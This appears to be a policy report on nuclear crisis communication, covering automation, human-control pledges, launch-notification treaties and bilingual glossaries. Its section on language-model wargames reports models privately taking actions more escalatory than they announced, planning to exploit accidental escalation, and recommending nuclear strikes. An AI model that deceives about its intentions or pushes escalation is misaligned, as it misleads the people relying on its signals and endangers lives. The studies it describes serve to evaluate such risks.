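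Automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output over one's own judgement, is strongest when people have little time. In March 2003 an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew, after its software classified the plane as an enemy missile. The operators had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to trust the system. Agahi's more recent example is the strike of 28 February 2026 on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people during a campaign in which the US military used AI to identify targets. The strike shows the danger of acting on intelligence that nobody has properly verified, but it is weaker evidence about AI unless the software contributed to the error.

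### Moves that nobody ordered

The Soviet Union also built a system, called Perimeter or Dead Hand, that could partly take over from its leaders to guarantee retaliation. According to *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), it monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear attack and, if it could not reach the leadership, passed launch authority to a lower-ranking official at its controls.

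Schwartz and Horowitz worry that a state could use automation to back up an aggressive threat. In a survey experiment, they gave British members of parliament and the general public a scenario in which Russia invaded Estonia and threatened to attack NATO countries, including Britain, with nuclear weapons if they helped Estonia. Respondents found the threat more credible when Russia had automated it, and were more willing to back down. Survey respondents risk nothing by standing firm or giving way, so the result is better evidence of how the threat looks than of what a cabinet would do. Automation would also weaken the hotline, because a NATO leader who called Moscow might be talking to somebody who could no longer stop the attack, which would make any promise of restraint less reliable.

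Conventional weapons raise the same doubt more often, because they can act on their own long before anybody considers nuclear use. RAND explored this in a wargame, published in 2020 as *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, in which human players ran a future conflict in East Asia with autonomous systems on both sides. The players changed how much autonomy the systems had to show resolve, and the systems' speed led to unintended escalation. A single game can't show how likely such escalation is, but this one suggested a new source of misreading, since an opponent has to notice a software setting before it can take it as a signal.

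Autonomy also gives governments an excuse. A crisis line exists to carry innocent explanations such as "Our drone did that by itself", but a government that ordered the attack could say the same thing. The Russian officers who disowned the attackers in Syria in 2018 had to deny any connection with several hundred armed men. It would be easier to deny having given a machine an order, and the other side could hardly check without the machine's records.

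### Simulated crises with language models

Since 2024 researchers have put language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, in charge of imaginary countries in wargames. In the best known of the early studies, by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, most models escalated, often suddenly and without a reliable pattern, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Max Lamparth and colleagues gave a US–China crisis to both models and national security experts. Later papers describe their result differently. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) says the models were significantly more aggressive than the people, while *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) quotes a weaker statement from the study, that the models' responses "can be more aggressive". The models in both early studies are long out of date.

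Payne's simulation deals most directly with signals. Three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced its intended action and then privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

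The announcements became a poor guide to action as the stakes rose. Claude's action matched its announcement 84 per cent of the time at low levels of escalation, but in the middle range it went further than it had announced 70 per cent of the time. Its opponents did not adapt, although they had its record in memory. When one side took a nuclear step, which could be anything from an alert to a strike, the other de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

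Payne also added accidents. With a small probability, the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more escalatory one and told only the player responsible that the change was unintended. This happened at least once in 86 per cent of the games. In some cases the player responsible planned to exploit the accident, reasoning that its opponent would now think the player more reckless than it was.

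Gemini was nearly right about GPT-5.2's intention in a case that Payne treats as a failed prediction. It had noted that GPT-5.2's habit of "crying wolf" might hide a real attack, but forecast only a nuclear threat. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning, which the game's accident rule escalated to all-out nuclear war, so Gemini's reading made no difference to the outcome. Models reached all-out war three times in the tournament, and only one of those was a deliberate choice.

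Touchent tested how the language of a prompt affects AI models' advice. Nine models advised a country on the last move of a fictional board game in which it alone had nuclear weapons and the opponent could not retaliate. Each model faced three situations in four languages, with 30 runs of each combination. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 per cent of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. In a further test on the same situation, it recommended a launch in 93 per cent of runs when the English prompt told it to reason in English, and in 37 per cent when the same prompt told it to reason in Japanese. Five of the models recommended a launch in most runs whatever the language. Two governments could therefore give the same model the same facts and get different advice because their staff work in different languages.

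The largest test so far, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), asked eight models for advice in 151 scenarios. The scenarios, written by experts in international relations, had no winner. The test varied the country that the model was advising and, in some versions, added sentences about a threat to that country's survival and the option of a nuclear strike. It asked each question five times, with the possible answers in random order, and collected about 380,000 responses. In the crisis scenarios, models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of responses, depending on the model, but recommended using them in under 2 per cent.

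All five answers to a question agreed for only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. For 24 per cent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asks once sees a single well-written recommendation and does not know that another run might contradict it.

This benchmark also gives some evidence on whether models with similar training make the same mistakes. If they do, a second model would be a poor check on the first, and if Washington and Beijing both relied on tools that misread the same ambiguous move, their errors could reinforce each other. In the crisis scenarios, the models differed more than that fear suggests, with significant differences between 27 of the 28 possible pairs. But they did share some tendencies. Seven of the eight chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, where the average was 31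 per cent, against 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that this need not be bias, since states have different nuclear doctrines. The shared tendency could still mislead an analyst who treated agreement among several models as independent confirmation of what Pyongyang was about to do.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 studies, with very different results:

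| Study | The model's task | Use of nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a country through a crisis | 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | The same, with a fixed last turn | Every game |
| Touchent | Choose the last move of a game against an opponent that cannot retaliate | 93 to 100% of runs, depending on situation and language |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five responses to a crisis | Under 2% of responses |

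The measures differ, but the results vary far too widely to call the model simply warlike or cautious. Payne's games had winners and losers. Touchent told the model that its leaders expected it to win and wrote the rules so that launching was always the best move. A government that tested a model in one of these settings would learn little about the model's behaviour in another, which is a good reason to distrust any single safety test.

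The experiments are even weaker evidence of how governments would behave. Real leaders have advisers, allies and people who would die in a nuclear war, and they can ignore a recommendation. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models'. They acknowledge that their fixed options left out private signalling, consulting allies and asking for more information, which are the main uses of a crisis channel. Payne's players could announce intentions but not hold a conversation. Nobody has yet published a comparable test of whether leaders with AI advisers understand each other's messages better or worse than leaders without them.

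### Human control, and what it leaves out

On 16 November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It was the first time China had publicly agreed to this with the United States, and Scharre and Depp call it a valuable first step. The statement covers only the decision itself, whereas the United States, Britain and France had committed in August 2022 to human control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions. Depending on how a government reads it, "informing" could cover warning assessments and translated messages.

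The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) collects the pledges of the seven nuclear-armed states other than Israel and North Korea.

| State | Recent statement | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | May 2026 | Informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
| Britain and France | Joint paper with the United States, August 2022 | All actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use |
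| China | White paper, November 2025 | Ultimate human responsibility, and human control of weapons systems |
| Russia | Report for the 2026 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty | A "decisive role" for human involvement and judgement in the nuclear field |
| India | February 2026 | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons |
| Pakistan | Reply to a UN resolution of December 2024 | Support for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons |

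The nuclear powers have been less willing to make commitments at the UN. On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command systems by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea were among those that voted against it (United Nations record), while China, India and Pakistan abstained (RSIS, 2026). The resolution calls for human control and oversight of entire nuclear command, control and communications systems. This is broader than a promise to keep the final decision under human control, which may be one reason states that had made that promise did not vote for the resolution. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies for putting human control and oversight into practice.

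The nuclear powers have not yet agreed on a definition of human control, and the Arms Control Association found no active discussions among the major ones on how to apply or enforce it. The five that belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty met in New York in the week of 5 October 2026, but by November none had described what they discussed, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026).

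The narrower pledges rule out little. The Soviet Union could have deployed Perimeter and still claimed to have a human in the loop, because a human official would have given the final order. A president who approves a strike in six minutes because a program has rated an attack as certain would also satisfy the Biden–Xi wording. Petrov's presence was useful in 1983 because he had another source to check and was willing to tell his superiors that the computer was wrong.

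Kimball wants governments to go further by keeping AI that assists early warning physically disconnected from launch systems, and by not using AI to select nuclear targets. Keeping the systems separate would prevent a false alarm from triggering a launch without a human order, but the alarm could still persuade a person to give that order. The pledges also don't cover conventional drones that might hit a nuclear base, or software that summarises an adversary's letter before a leader reads it. Because outsiders can't see how another state makes its decisions, each government has to rely on the others' assurances that a person is in control.

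## Do formal agreements still give rules for a crisis?

On 21 November 2024 Russia struck the Ukrainian city of Dnipro with the Oreshnik, a new nuclear-capable ballistic missile. It had notified the United States beforehand, according to Pacific Forum. The Kremlin said that Russia sent the notice half an hour before the launch and was not obliged to do so. Russia probably had no obligation, because the 1988 US-Soviet agreement on launch notices covers only intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles, and the Oreshnik has a shorter range. But more than thirty years of notices under that agreement had given both sides a link, a format and staff on duty.

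Between 1971 and 1989, the United States and the Soviet Union made a series of formal agreements with rules for a crisis. India, Pakistan and China later made their own. These agreements often cover less than their titles suggest.

### What Washington and Moscow promised each other

The US-Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents of 30 September 1971 came out of the first strategic arms talks. According to Pacific Forum, the Soviets wanted safeguards against unauthorised launches, joint action against attacks by third parties, and limits on where submarines and nuclear-armed aircraft could go. The Americans wanted notifications, and mostly got them. Each side must tell the other immediately about an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that could set off a nuclear weapon. It must also give notice before launching missiles that will leave its territory in the other's direction.

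A third duty matters most for satellites and computer networks. Each side must notify the other immediately if its warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if it sees signs of interference with those systems or their communications, whenever this could create a risk of nuclear war. A victim of interference would therefore have to reveal its loss to the state it suspects, though it would also decide whether the risk was serious enough to report. The agreement lets a government ask for information about an unexplained nuclear incident, but the other side does not have to answer.

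The false alarm of September 1983 seems to fit this clause, but as far as is known, Moscow sent no notice. An officer with only a few minutes to judge a warning is unlikely to use that time to notify the suspected attacker.

The 1973 agreement on preventing nuclear war is broader and vaguer. Alpha History's *Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War* (1973) reproduces the text, in which each side promises not to threaten or use force against the other, its allies or "other countries" where this might endanger peace, though both have invaded other countries since. Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War* quotes the more practical clause, which requires them to "immediately enter into urgent consultations" if there is a risk of nuclear conflict. The clause does not specify who should call whom, or whether either side may raise its alert level before consulting.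 Four months after signing, the United States put its nuclear forces on alert before its reply to Brezhnev had reached the Soviet embassy.

The launch agreement of 31 May 1988 is much more precise. Each side gives at least 24 hours' notice, through the risk reduction centres, of any launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, whatever its direction. The notice gives the planned date, the launch area and the area of impact. Under the text published by the Federation of American Scientists, a notice stays valid for four days, so a short delay needs no new message. Negotiators had been working on this as part of START, a treaty to cut strategic weapons, but separated it to finish it sooner. According to a White House statement from the Reagan Library (1988), the Soviets accepted the idea on a Sunday and the ministers signed on the Tuesday. The notices have outlived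 the treaties on weapons numbers, probably because they were agreed separately.

A companion agreement of September 1989 requires 14 days' notice of one major strategic exercise with heavy bombers each year. Both agreements have no end date, and either side can leave on 12 months' notice.

### Interference "in proximity"

The two countries' most senior military officers signed the *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities*, which appeared in the United Nations Treaty Series in 1990. It deals with straying into the other's territory, using lasers that could injure people or damage equipment, obstructing forces in areas that both sides have marked for special caution, and interfering with command and control networks. It defines interference as actions that "hamper, interrupt or limit" the systems that carry signals and information for controlling armed forces. Taken alone,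 that definition would cover jamming or hacking a nuclear command system.

The rest of the text limits which interference the agreement covers. It applies to armed forces operating "in proximity" to each other in peacetime, and the interference must be able to harm personnel or damage equipment. Equipment means ships, aircraft and ground hardware, and the definition of aircraft excludes spacecraft, so a ground station counts but a satellite does not. The agreement clearly covers a ship that jams the radio of another ship nearby, but it probably doesn't cover a programmer on another continent or the hackers of a civilian intelligence service.

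Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It* suggests the clause as a model for rules on cyber incidents. Its procedure may be more worth copying than its definition. A unit that detects interference may tell the other side that it believes them responsible. If the other side finds that it is responsible, it must stop quickly, but it does not have to explain or apologise. A similar rule for satellites would let a government end an intrusion without admitting to it.

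### Asian agreements and their gaps

India and Pakistan agreed on 3 October 2005 to notify each other of ballistic missile tests at least three days before the start of a five-day launch window. They also promised to keep launch sites and flight paths at least 40 kilometres from the border and the Line of Control, and impact points at least 75 kilometres away. The foreign ministries and the two high commissions exchange the notices. A second agreement, from February 2007, covers accidents involving nuclear weapons.

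Neither the 2005 agreement on missile tests nor the 2007 agreement on nuclear accidents covered the BrahMos cruise missile that India fired into Pakistan by mistake in 2022. The 2005 agreement leaves out cruise missiles and the 2007 one applies only to nuclear weapons, so the two governments had no rule for an accidental launch of a conventional missile. The 2005 agreement also permits several launches in one window, which Pacific Forum thinks could increase fears that a test might hide a surprise attack.

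Russia wanted an agreement with China because most Chinese intercontinental missile tests fly north or north-east, towards Russian territory. Under the agreement of 13 October 2009, the two countries give at least 24 hours' notice of launches of ballistic missiles with a range above 2,000 kilometres, and report again within 48 hours of the launch. The agreement covers Chinese launches towards the west, north-west, north and north-east, and Russian launches towards the east, north-east, south and south-east. The notices are confidential, and each side may now leave out two launches a year. Because the rules allow an innocent launch without notice, the absence of a notice is less informative.

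| Agreement | Main duty | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet, nuclear accidents, 1971 | Report accidents, unidentified objects and interference with warning systems | Listed as in force in January 2020 |
| US–Soviet, prevention of nuclear war, 1973 | Consult urgently when nuclear conflict threatens | Listed as in force in January 2020 |
| US–Soviet, missile launches, 1988 | 24 hours' notice | In force |
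| US–Soviet, dangerous military activities, 1989 | Avoid four kinds of dangerous conduct, and stop interference | Listed as in force in January 2020 |
| US–Soviet, strategic exercises, 1989 | 14 days' notice of one exercise a year | In force |
| India–Pakistan, missile tests, 2005 | Three days' notice | In force, with complaints about missed notices |
| India–Pakistan, nuclear accidents, 2007 | Report accidents | Unclear since 2022 |
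| Russia–China, missile launches, 2009 | 24 hours' notice in certain directions | Runs to 16 December 2030 |
| US–Russia, New START, 2010 | Limits on weapons, with inspections and notices | Expired 5 February 2026 |

The January 2020 entries come from Russia Matters. Since then, Russia has publicly left or suspended several other arms agreements but has announced no such step for those of 1971, 1973 and 1989, which suggests that they are still in force. Their legal status is little evidence that a duty officer in Moscow or Washington would think of them.

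### The rocket from Andøya

On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. It looked to Russian radar crews like a missile from an American submarine, perhaps a first shot meant to blind their radars. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his "nuclear briefcase", the portable terminal for nuclear orders, for the first time. Within minutes the Russians could see that the rocket was not heading for Russia. It came down near Spitsbergen, in the Arctic.

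Norway had notified about 30 countries, including Russia, weeks before the launch. According to the usual account, the notice never got from the officials who received it to the radar crews. Some specialists doubt that the episode was as dangerous as popular versions suggest, since the warning system detected the mistake in time. But the alarm still reached the president, even though Norway had given proper notice.

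The 1988 agreement did not help, because Norway was not a party to it and the rocket was not a strategic missile. Notices under that agreement take a shorter route in Russia, where the risk reduction centre is in the defence ministry. The American centre is in the State Department, so diplomats have to pass a Russian notice to the military before it reaches anyone monitoring for launches. Each extra office might lose the notice. If it passes through five offices and each forwards 99 notices out of 100, about one in 20 never arrives, and the sender won't know because the first office has acknowledged it.

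The incident encouraged a more ambitious plan. In June 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to set up a centre in Moscow where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would share data from both countries' warning systems around the clock. An officer who saw a strange launch could have asked a counterpart in the same room about it. The centre never opened. The governments argued over money, taxes and legal liability, and Russia objected to American missile defences. The two governments gave up after Russia violated the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Pacific Forum concludes from this history that modest, clearly defined agreements last, while broad and intrusive ones tend to fail.

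### What ended with New START

New START was the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and required the two countries to notify each other when they moved or changed their weapons. Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists told Michigan Public (2026) that they exchanged more than 25,000 of these notices.

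Most of that exchange ended well before the treaty did. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 and stopped sending data and notices, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026). From 1 June that year, the United States withheld notices about the location of its missiles and launchers, as well as measurements from its test flights, Reuters reported in *US to stop giving Russia some New START nuclear arms data* (2023). If nearly all the 25,000 notices date from the treaty's first twelve years, the two sides exchanged about six a day in that period.

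New START's legal limits ended when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to observe them for another year but never got a formal American answer. In its *Statement* on the expiration (2026), the Russian Foreign Ministry declared both countries free of any obligations under the treaty. Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (2026) reports that six days after the expiry, Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. An American official then denied that the two countries had any such understanding, according to RFE/RL's *New START*.

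For crisis communication, the loss of notices matters more than the loss of limits. If American satellites saw Russian bombers gathering at an unfamiliar airfield in 2015, Russia might already have sent a notice explaining the transfer. Now analysts have to work out the reason themselves, and when tensions are high they will be inclined to assume the worst.

Notices of missile launches and of the annual strategic exercise continue because they rest on the separate agreements of 1988 and 1989. The State Department confirmed in April 2025 that these agreements did not depend on New START. Before the treaty expired, Ryabkov warned that what happened next "also depends on U.S. conduct", according to Interfax's *Vacuum in arms control will appear from Feb 2026*. He still stood by the agreements in June 2026. The notices are confidential, so the public evidence that they continue is that both governments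 say so and neither has accused the other of stopping.

### A few hours' warning from Beijing

China has no launch notification agreement with the United States. On 25 September 2024 it fired an intercontinental missile more than 11,000 kilometres into the Pacific, its first such test there since 1980. It gave the United States, Australia, France, Japan and New Zealand less than 24 hours' notice, according to CSIS's *China’s SLBM Test Underscores the Importance of a Ballistic Missile Launch Notification Agreement* (2026). China's 2009 agreement with Russia did not apply because the missile flew away from Russia.

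On 6 July 2026 a Chinese submarine fired another missile with a dummy warhead into the Pacific. CSIS reports that the United States and Japan got only hours' notice, while Australia got about 23 hours. The Arms Control Association's *China Tests Submarine-Launched Missile in Pacific* reports that New Zealand's foreign minister also spoke of "hours". The Chinese navy said it had notified "relevant countries" and called the launch routine. Washington called the notice "insufficient", according to Asia Society's *PLA Watch 25*. On 11 August the United States and 40 other countries called for at least 24 hours' notice of ballistic missile tests.

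An hour's warning could be enough for a radar crew if the notice reached it directly. But a notice from Beijing must first pass through embassies, ministries and military headquarters, and the 1995 case suggests why 24 hours is safer. Pacific Forum thinks Beijing may fear that earlier notice would help the United States gather intelligence on the launch, since a few hours leaves little time to move ships and aircraft into place. Beijing may also want to avoid attention to how many missiles it tests.

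In May, Pacific Forum hoped that China's 2024 notice might lead to a formal agreement. The July test shows that China is willing to give notice again on its own terms, but China has not accepted that other countries are entitled to it.

### Declarations without duties

The 191 members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty met from 27 April to 22 May 2026 for their periodic review. As in 2015 and 2022, they failed to agree on a final text. According to Perry World House (2026), a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, the chair could not get consensus even after cutting the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles. *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (Flatoff, Liang and Clarke, 2026) reported that the conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, called the failure "not surprising".

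A final text would have been a political commitment, so its absence does not cancel any duty to notify or consult. The division among the five nuclear powers in the treaty is more serious. That same month, Britain, France and the United States called for a multilateral mechanism to announce missile and space launches, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, wrote in a November 2026 briefing that the United States had proposed both launch notices and crisis communication among the five, and that neither proposal had "yet gained consensus".

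On 19 November Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen, repeated the 1985 statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable. Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

Woolf (2026), in *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition*, recommended something similar four months earlier. She argues that without treaties the nuclear powers should rely more on informal norms, and could begin by reissuing old statements about the dangers of unrestrained competition. Reissuing them is easy and may help diplomats who want to start talks, but it doesn't give a duty officer a procedure like the one in the 1988 agreement, which specifies what to send, to whom and by when.

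### Does technology outrun the texts?

Sceptics object that diplomats take years to write a rule, and that by then the technology has changed. Some older clauses support this objection. The Russia–China agreement depends on the direction of a launch, but in 2021 China tested a system that could reach Russia by going the other way round the Earth. The 1989 agreement leaves out spacecraft, on which both militaries now rely.

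The most outdated clauses specify a type of hardware or a direction of launch. The 1971 clause instead specifies an effect, interference with warning systems and their communications, so it applies to cyberattacks as well as jamming. The 1988 agreement does specify particular missiles, but these have changed much less than computers.

Perry World House thinks people overstate the problem for AI. It argues that the speed that matters is how fast armed forces can absorb a technology into their training, doctrine and routines, and they do this slowly enough for an agreement made now to stay relevant for years. It also sees an advantage in AI's commercial origins. Companies' standards and testing practices are partly public, so governments could refer to them in an agreement without exposing secret programmes.

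But states may not sign an agreement even if it would last. Perry World House itself lists as an obstacle that states want to stay flexible in the early stages of adopting a technology, and cites the political scientist Justin Canfil's *The Opacity Trap* (2026), an article on why states wait to govern new technologies. A government that does not yet know what AI will do for its warning systems can't tell which limits it would later regret. If armed forces adopt AI slowly, an agreement would stay relevant for longer, but governments would also stay uncertain for longer, which may delay the agreement.

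The history of launch notices fits both arguments. The Soviet Union flew the first intercontinental missile in 1957, but the superpowers did not agree to announce every test until 1988. By then both knew their missiles well and had little to lose by giving a date and an area. The agreement has worked for the 38 years since. A similar delay for AI would leave the nuclear powers without rules until the 2050s. They could start with notices and consultations, which would require them to give up much less than limits on the systems would.

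Perry World House's argument is strongest for tools used within large organisations, such as missile-warning software, and weaker for attacks on crisis lines. An intelligence service that learned to forge a digital signature would need no new doctrine to use the technique. The companies that announced cryptographic weaknesses in December 2026 are also withholding their methods, so rules are not always easier to write for technologies with commercial origins. Negotiators could follow the 1971 example and require governments to report signs of interference with a crisis line, whatever the method.

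## Would shared definitions prevent misreading?

The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents requires Washington and Moscow to report signs of interference with their warning systems, but it doesn't define interference. One officer may take the word to mean only jamming, while another may also include a log-in by an unknown user at a ground station. When governments write in different languages, a translator chooses the word an officer reads.

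American and Chinese scientists met for almost 20 years to discuss arms control and still found that they understood some terms differently, even with interpreters and bilingual colleagues in the room. Sethi (2012) repeats a description of nuclear talks between the two countries as "chickens talking with ducks" in *Can China and The U.S. Speak ‘Nuclear’?*.

### Four glossaries and their gaps

Experts and officials have produced at least four glossaries that bear on crisis messages.

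| Glossary | Who wrote it | Size |
|---|---|---|
| US–Chinese nuclear terms, 2008 | Committees of scientists from both countries | About 1,000 terms |
| Nuclear terms of the five nuclear-weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, 2015 and 2022 | A working group of the five governments | 60 new terms in 2022 |
| US–Russian cyber terms, 2011 and 2014 | Experts from the EastWest Institute and Moscow State University | 20 terms, then 20 more |
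| US–Chinese AI terms, since 2024 | Experts from a dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University | Two parallel lists; the American one has grown by ten terms |

Five Americans and ten Chinese wrote the National Academy of Sciences' *English-Chinese, Chinese-English Nuclear Security Glossary*. Eight of the Chinese came from the institutes that design China's nuclear weapons. For most terms, the group only paired an English word with a Chinese one. They wrote joint definitions where a term had several possible translations, and listed separate meanings where a phrase was ambiguous even in its own language. "Extended nuclear deterrence", for example, can mean threatening nuclear retaliation to prevent a nuclear attack on an ally, or to prevent a conventional attack on oneself or an ally. In another entry, they warn that American strategists use "dissuasion" for discouraging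 a rival from starting a military competition, while the French *la dissuasion* means deterrence.

The American and Chinese teams argued over "assassin's mace", which Americans use for a supposed Chinese plan to defeat a stronger enemy with a sudden technological blow. According to Physics Today's *US, China settle on nuclear terms*, the Chinese dismissed it as American jargon until they learned that Jiang Zemin, a former president, had used it in a speech. "Crisis stability" matters more in an emergency, but the glossary gives its Chinese equivalent without defining it.

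The National Academies say this project led to an official glossary by the P5, the five nuclear-weapon states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises. China coordinated the work. The second edition (P5, 2022) mostly covers technical subjects such as reactors, inspections and detonators. Its part on strategic policy has only three terms: "de-target", "nuclear declaratory policy" and "positive security assurances". The group worked by consensus, so any of the five could keep a word out. In The Diplomat's *US-China Strategic Nuclear Terminology* (2016), the Chinese expert Li lists important terms missing from a glossary, apparently the P5's first edition. They include "arms race" and the difference between deterrence and compellence, which means forcing an opponent to do something.

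Even an agreed definition can mislead. The P5 define "de-target" as a measure under which missiles are not aimed at any state's territory in peacetime. If Russia wrote in a crisis that it had de-targeted its missiles, an American president might think they could not strike the United States soon. But crews can load new targets within minutes, and the definition leaves unclear whether a crisis still counts as peacetime.

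The EastWest Institute's *Russia-U.S. Bilateral on Cybersecurity* announced the first 20 cyber terms in April 2011. Godwin, Kulpin and colleagues (2014) added the other 20 in *Critical Terminology Foundations (updated version)*. Experts agreed on both sets of terms. Gady and Austin write in *Russia, The United States, And Cyber Diplomacy* that the Russian and U.S. governments had failed to reach a common understanding on most aspects of cybersecurity.

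### When "deterrence" is a demand

The 2008 glossary translates "deterrence" as *weishe* and defines it as preventing an action through fear of the consequences. It translates "compellence" separately, as *weibi*. But the Chinese military uses *weishe* for both. *Understanding Weishe* (Rice, 2025) quotes Chinese military writers who say that *weishe* can stop an opponent from acting or force an opponent to act. A 2020 Chinese strategy textbook lists *weishe* activities that range from displaying advanced weapons to information attacks and warning strikes.

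The word "strategic" adds to the confusion. Americans often use it as a euphemism for "nuclear", whereas for the Chinese military it means "critical", according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How to Avoid Misunderstanding Chinese Nuclear Weapons Policy*. Strategic *weishe* can be nuclear, but Rice shows that it also covers conventional forces, space, information and the mobilisation of the population.

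Suppose in a crisis over Taiwan, Beijing writes that its forces are carrying out strategic *weishe* activities east of the island. An American translator translates this as "strategic deterrence activities". The president might conclude that China has put nuclear forces on alert, when it has moved only ships and conventional missiles. He might also think China just wants him to refrain from something, and that he can safely leave his own ships where they are. But if Beijing was demanding that the ships leave, it will take his inaction as a refusal.

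The mistake can also happen in the other direction. An American assurance that an aircraft carrier is there "for deterrence" may reach a Chinese leader as *weishe*, an attempt to make China submit. Human and machine translators would not necessarily notice a problem, because *weishe* is the dictionary translation of "deterrence". Rice leaves *weishe* untranslated, and a hotline translator could do the same and add a short note on what it covers. Washington could do this without Beijing's agreement, since the receiving side translates the messages.

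### Stability and security

Some Chinese terms mean much the same as their Western counterparts. CNA's *PRC Writings on Strategic Deterrence* (2023) finds that Chinese authors usually define strategic stability much as Western authors do, as a situation in which adversaries have no incentive to escalate to nuclear war or engage in an arms race.

Western definitions differ from one another. The Brookings Institution's *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) defines strategic stability as a temporary condition in which neither side has a rational incentive to use military force against the other. If Beijing wrote that an operation "does not threaten strategic stability", it might mean only that the operation would not lead to nuclear war, but an American adviser using the Brookings definition could read the statement as a promise not to attack at all.

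CNA adds that Chinese authors describe China's relationship with the United States as asymmetric strategic stability, because the two countries' capabilities are unequal. Officials in Beijing might therefore hear an American offer to "preserve strategic stability" as an offer to preserve China's inferiority.

"Information security" and "cybersecurity" differ more in meaning. Americans usually use "cybersecurity" to mean the protection of networks and data. In Russian and Chinese official usage, "information security" also covers the content carried over those networks, so foreign propaganda can count as a threat. If Moscow complained of an American attack on its information security, Washington might search for malicious code when the complaint was about broadcasts or social media. If Washington promised in reply to respect Russia's information security, Moscow could take that as a promise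 to silence its critics abroad.

The experts working on cyber terms began with words that contained "cyber", such as cyberspace and cyber attack, the EastWest Institute reported. Route Fifty's *US-Russian dictionary defines cyber war, other concepts* (2011) says they defined cyberspace as a kind of electronic medium for information. This definition leaves aside who may control what passes through the medium, which is probably one reason they could agree on it.

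### What "loss of control" means

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing have held talks between American and Chinese experts on AI since October 2019. Each side writes its own definitions and publishes them for the other to read. In February 2025 the two sides proposed 20 terms about AI risk, and each defined nine of them, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

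The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua CISS define "loss of control" differently, and in a crisis the difference could matter within minutes. Brookings uses the term to mean that humans cannot direct or oversee an AI system. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) also includes a system that fails to follow the objectives humans intended for it.

Suppose a Chinese drone mistakes an American ship for its target, flies towards it and turns back as soon as its operators order it to. Under the Chinese definition, the operators briefly lost control of the drone, but under the American one they never did, because it obeyed them. If Beijing honestly reports a loss of control while the drone is still turning, the American captain may shoot it down, thinking that its operators cannot stop it.

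The two lists also treat autonomous weapons differently. The American definition covers any weapon that can select and attack targets on its own once activated, even if an operator can override it. Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) uses China's official category of "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. One of the category's five features is that nobody can stop the weapon after activation, so a weapon that an operator can switch off falls outside it. If Beijing promised to keep unacceptable autonomous weapons away from Taiwan, some Chinese drones there might still choose their own targets.

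### Messages without adjectives

Fixed formats avoid many of these problems because the sender fills in numbers and chooses from a list instead of composing sentences. The date and areas in a launch notice mean the same thing whether or not anyone calls the missile strategic. Ships similarly use pre-agreed codes. In the International Code of Signals, the flags N and C together mean that a vessel is in distress and needs immediate help, and each crew can look up the meaning in its own language.

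Formats work best for planned events and observable facts. After a satellite failure, a cyber intrusion or an AI malfunction, the sender often does not know the most important information or does not want to reveal it.

| Event | What a form could state | What it could not express |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite failure | The time, the region affected, "cause unknown" | How strongly the government suspects an attack, and how it would react to a second failure |
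| Cyber intrusion | The time, the effect, a request to stop | Whether the intruder was only reading data or preparing to destroy something |
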